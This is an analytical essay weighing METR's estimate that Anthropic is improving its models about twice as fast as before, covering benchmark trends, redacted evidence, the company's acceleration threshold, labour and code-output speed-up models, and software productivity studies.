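The most detailed evidence on whether AI is already speeding up AI research comes from one company, Anthropic, where the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR called this estimate highly uncertain and would not have been surprised if the figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

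### Two years of benchmark progress in one

The main published measurement is Anthropic's capability index, the AECI, which used to rise about 13.6 points a year. METR estimates that this rate has increased 1.9-fold. The index would then be rising about 26 points a year, or roughly two years of earlier progress in one.

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's main AECI estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
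| METR's alternative ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including other developers' models | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval covers only the noise within one analysis. Changing the analysis can shift the estimate just as much, and the lowest alternative estimate shows hardly any acceleration. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations for the 1.4: Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

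A ratio can also be high because the old rate was unusually low. If Anthropic's normal pace were 17 points a year, the new pace would be only 1.5 times as fast. EconoTimes reports that METR listed slow past growth and overfitting to benchmarks as reasons its estimate might be too high. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, which makes differences between its best models harder to measure.

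Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could reasonably see a single step at Claude Mythos Preview and no change in the slope. Adding the unreleased internal models makes that reading hard to defend, and raises the estimate from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic system card to 1.9. So the data points that best support a lasting acceleration come from models that outsiders can't test.

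In May, *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) had considered some more ordinary explanations for Anthropic's rise, including catching up with competitors and a one-off increase in compute. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Its study is less decisive about whether Anthropic was catching up, especially since OpenAI's pace had already picked up in 2024.

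The AECI covers only tasks with clear answers. Anthropic could therefore be getting two years of benchmark progress in one year without its models becoming much better at choosing a new research direction. Newsroom America gives that as an example of work where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers had seen "signs of life".

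### How much of the acceleration AI caused

METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace of progress rose from 100 to 200, for example, AI would account for 80 of the additional 100, and without it the pace would be about 120. METR thinks other factors also contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025.

Readers can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, as it was entitled to do with anything that wasn't public. The missing material includes detailed estimates of AI's contribution, data on algorithmic improvements, intermediate training measures and forecasts for future models, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic told METR that it wanted to remove information that could help other developers go faster. That reason is believable, because competitors would benefit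 from knowing which research methods are working.

Publishing the redacted evidence might not have settled the matter, because METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed. METR also lacked free access to the company's systems, and Anthropic turned down some of METR's requests for data.

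There are still some reasons to trust METR's judgement. It took no payment beyond free tokens, which it used mostly for data analysis, and it disclosed potential conflicts of interest. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could jeopardise its future access. But the 80% figure is still the opinion of a few well-informed people, and it deserves less confidence than the finding that benchmark scores are rising faster.

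Staff surveys are weak evidence. In informal polls on Slack, some Anthropic employees put their own speed-up from AI as high as twelvefold, but METR gave the answers little weight because the employees had hardly thought about them. In its May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had already objected to a staff survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing, and concluded that the results were little evidence of the overall risk.

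Tadepalli raises a more interesting problem with the 80%. If AI lets researchers test more ideas, Anthropic has a strong incentive to buy more chips for testing them. Training compute for the final models may have grown no faster than before while compute for experiments did. Tadepalli uses a model in which

algorithmic progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

Quadrupling both inputs would make progress four times as fast, but quadrupling labour alone would make it only 2.1 times as fast. Allowing for an increase in both inputs, Tadepalli estimates that AI accounts for less than 50% of the acceleration.

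AI may have caused the chip purchases too, by making experiments more worthwhile. That would help explain what happened at Anthropic, but it wouldn't help predict what AI researchers could do with a fixed stock of chips. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety work, but Anthropic dropped that part of the study midway. A full account of compute for experiments would be more useful here than another survey.

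### Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration

Whether the figure is above or below 2 matters for Anthropic's safety policy, which contains a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) breaks this threshold into two parts. First, Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. Second, it must be plausible that AI caused the acceleration, rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs.

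In its August risk report, Anthropic said that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code added to its production systems. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) also reports that the company thought AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

The private version was less clear-cut. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that its central estimate was just under 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but admitted that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR analyzed the private numbers itself and found that one of the main indicators pointed to a 1.97-fold speed-up. It thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of mid-July posed low catastrophic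 risks, but calls it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

The difference between 1.97 and 2 is meaningless because the plausible range runs from 1.3 to 3. Anthropic's public wording was defensible, but it understated how close the call was.

In early November, Anthropic said in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, thought the company had already crossed it. On 10 November Anthropic amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The policy allows either basis. The amendment is therefore neither an admission that AI has already doubled the pace nor independent confirmation of METR's estimate.

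### From doubled progress to a tenfold speed-up in labour

Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast. She infers the effect on labour from progress in capabilities, and each step of that inference adds an assumption.

Suppose effective compute is a good stand-in for capability, and that it used to double four times a year, twice because of more training compute and twice because of better algorithms. Progress then speeds up to eight doublings a year. If training compute still supplies only two of them, algorithms have to supply the other six, three times as many as before. If algorithms had supplied two-thirds of the old progress instead of half, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra considers a speedup of 2.5 to 3 times reasonable, then widens the range to 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about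 the acceleration and AI's part in it.

To estimate how much labour faster algorithmic progress would take, Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute are equally important and that σ, the elasticity of substitution between them, is 1. Research effort is then the square root of the product of labour and experiment compute. If experiment compute stays on its old path, the labour needed rises with the square of the speedup, so making algorithms improve 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times the labour.

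Finally, Cotra raises the estimate to about 10, because several months of faster progress have already used up some of the easier ideas. Her estimate is surprisingly close to the twelvefold speed-up in the staff polls, though METR gave those polls little weight.

The result is sensitive to nearly every assumption. The table starts from the version that needs nine times the labour, without the last adjustment for harder ideas, and changes one assumption at a time.

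| Assumption | Labour speed-up needed |
|---|---|
| Progress doubles, and algorithms supplied half of the old pace | 9 |
| Algorithms supplied two-thirds of the old pace | 6.3 |
| Algorithms supplied nearly all of the old pace | 4 |
| Progress is only 1.4 times as fast | 3.2 |
| Anthropic has twice the experiment compute it would otherwise have had | 4.5 |
| σ is 0.7 instead of 1 | 26 |

Most of these changes lower the figure, and at least two of them are likely, because Kaplan says that algorithms have dominated recent progress and Tadepalli's argument implies extra experiment compute. A low σ would raise the figure a lot. If σ were 0.5, no amount of labour would be enough, because with equal weights it could never more than double research effort. The figure could be ten, but about four or five seems at least as likely.

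Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines a fourfold productivity gain as one where Anthropic would be equally willing to keep its AI or to lose it in exchange for technical staff who did four hours' work in every hour, including meetings, thinking and writing. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the post, thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's models were that useful. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

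Hiring four times as many people would achieve much less, because they would duplicate each other's work and need managing. Cotra compares a tenfold speed-up to putting each researcher in a bubble where ten days pass for every day outside.

### Why the speed-up has to keep growing

A one-off boost from AI would fade because faster progress uses up easy ideas sooner. The boost from a sudden 18-fold increase in chip researchers would have faded for the same reason.

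Suppose r is 1, meaning that each doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes a doubling of research effort. Before AI helped much, hiring and chip purchases doubled research effort every year, and efficiency doubled every year too. Then AI makes researchers 6.25 times as productive. By Cotra's square-root rule, algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast, or 2.5 doublings a year.

Keeping up 2.5 doublings a year requires research effort to grow 5.7-fold every year. Hiring and chips still provide only a doubling, so AI has to provide the remaining factor of 2.8. AI contributes by speeding up labour, but research effort grows only with the square root of labour, so the speed-up has to grow eightfold in a year. It starts at 6.25 and must reach about 10 after three months and 50 after a year.

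If researchers remained 6.25 times as productive as they had been without AI, the pace would still fall to about 1.7 doublings a year after six months and 1.4 after twelve. Most of the acceleration would be gone within a year.

If ideas get harder to find more slowly, the speed-up in labour doesn't need to grow as much. With an r of 2, it would need to grow 2.8-fold in a year instead of eightfold. With an r below 1, it would need to grow more than eightfold. A constant speed-up isn't enough in either case, so if AI really has kept Anthropic's progress at double the old pace for months, its help must have been increasing.

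Cotra expects the acceleration to keep increasing, because better models will automate more of the work. If it compounds, the simplest extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year, but this requires the help from AI to grow faster than the amount needed to keep the pace of progress constant. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But METR isn't confident of this, and Anthropic redacted its analysis of several specific bottlenecks.

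### What eight times as much code implies

A second estimate of the speed-up is based on researchers' output. Anthropic has reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code into the shared code per person per day as in 2021 to 2024. The multiple was 2.5 in the last quarter of 2025 and 5.8 in the first quarter of 2026, so it was rising quickly, as Cotra's argument requires.

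Coding is only part of research. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time on it, and AI helps with nothing else. In the simplest model, a researcher's output is the square root of the product of code and all other work, so eight times the code makes the researcher 2.8 times as productive.

The answer hardly depends on whether extra code can replace the rest of the work, as long as researchers divide their time sensibly.

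| How easily code replaces other work | Speed-up in coding itself | Share of time now spent coding | Speed-up in the researcher's whole output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly (elasticity 0.5) | 23 times | 17% | 2.7 times |
| Moderately (elasticity 1) | 8 times | 50% | 2.8 times |
| Easily (elasticity 2) | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.9 times |

In the first row, extra code is not worth much by itself, so researchers spend less of the day coding and use the saved time for other things. To still produce eight times as much code, they would need AI to have made coding extremely fast. In the last row, they code nearly all day, so a smaller speed-up is enough. The lower value of extra code in the first row and the larger speed-up almost cancel.

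A bigger weakness is that eight times as much code may not mean eight times as much useful work. AI tends to write longer code than a person would for the same task. If its code is 1.8 times as long, the increase after adjusting for length is 4.4-fold, and the researcher's speed-up falls to 2.1. If half of the remaining code is for features or tests that barely matter and that nobody would have written by hand, the speed-up falls to 1.5. But AI also helps people analyse results and plan experiments. If it also tripled researchers' productivity at everything other than coding, eight times as much code would make them 4.9 times as productive overall.

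These figures should eventually agree with those Cotra derived from capabilities, but they don't yet. By Cotra's rule, a 2.8-fold speed-up in labour makes algorithms improve 1.7 times as fast. If algorithms used to supply half of overall progress, that makes overall progress only about a third faster. Doubling the pace of progress would take some combination of more help outside coding, further gains between spring and October, more experiment compute, and a larger role for algorithms. None of these is far-fetched, but the code figures alone don't support a tenfold speed-up.

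### Ordinary software work

Researchers outside AI companies have run controlled tests of how AI affects programmers' work. The best-known test, now dated, is from early 2025, when METR randomly allowed or forbade AI tools on tasks that experienced open-source developers were doing in their own projects. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025) presents the result as a snapshot of the tools of that time in one setting. In related work, AI agents' code often passed the automatic tests but very rarely passed a manual review.

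METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) indicates that newer models were speeding developers up rather than slowing them down. But the experiment had become unreliable by then, largely because many developers no longer wanted to do tasks without AI, presumably least of all the tasks where it helped most. The 2025 trial still shows that people can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down, which is another reason to distrust a twelvefold figure from Slack.

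Later studies have measured output instead. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the firm didn't have to undo a larger share of them, which suggests that the additional code wasn't mostly broken. But developers can meet such a target by making smaller or less important changes.

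MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match.

The gain shrinks because each later stage has its own limits. Suppose a team writes 20 changes a week and its reviewers can check 25. If AI triples the writing to 60 changes, the team can ship only 25, a quarter more than before. If AI also speeds up review, the bottleneck moves to the next stage, perhaps deciding what the product should do. Even without bottlenecks, additional features might add less value because the team has already built the ones its customers wanted most.

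An AI company can use a better training method without persuading anyone to download it, but it still has to choose which ideas to test, wait for chips and confirm the results in large models. The software studies therefore give good reason to expect some loss at Anthropic, though they are a poor guide to its size. They also suggest that the gain could rise suddenly later, when AI gets good at the stage that is holding back the others.

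### Earlier automation or an explosion

People who accept METR's estimate can still disagree about what it predicts. Davidson found strong support for earlier automation but only moderate support for an explosion. He reached this conclusion by dividing the feedback loop into three stages: better models supply more research labour, more labour produces more research effort, and more effort produces better models.

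He made his largest change to the first stage. Two years' worth of progress on the capability index seems to have produced far more useful labour than he would have predicted. If that relationship continues, fairly ordinary gains in capability could bring full automation quite soon.

He also thinks the third stage looks a little stronger. If part of the acceleration in late 2025 had nothing to do with AI, then progress had become easier for a while, and the same research effort produced more of it. This makes the findings hard for a sceptic to dismiss altogether. Anyone who accepts that progress has sped up but doubts that AI's labour caused it should conclude that research effort is more productive than they thought, unless hiring or experiment compute also sped up a lot.

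Davidson changed his mind least about the second stage. In his first version, from 12 November, he wrote that the doubling had ruled out strong views about compute bottlenecks, because only labour had accelerated. Six days later, he revised this to the more careful claim that the doubling counts against the most extreme of those views. A shortage of chips could still cap progress at several times today's pace, and a doubling is too small to test that.

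The revision was wise, because METR ruled out faster growth in training compute but not in other uses of compute. Anthropic's total spending on compute roughly tripled between the first and third quarters of 2026. If much of that paid for experiments, its researchers haven't yet had to work with more labour but no more chips.
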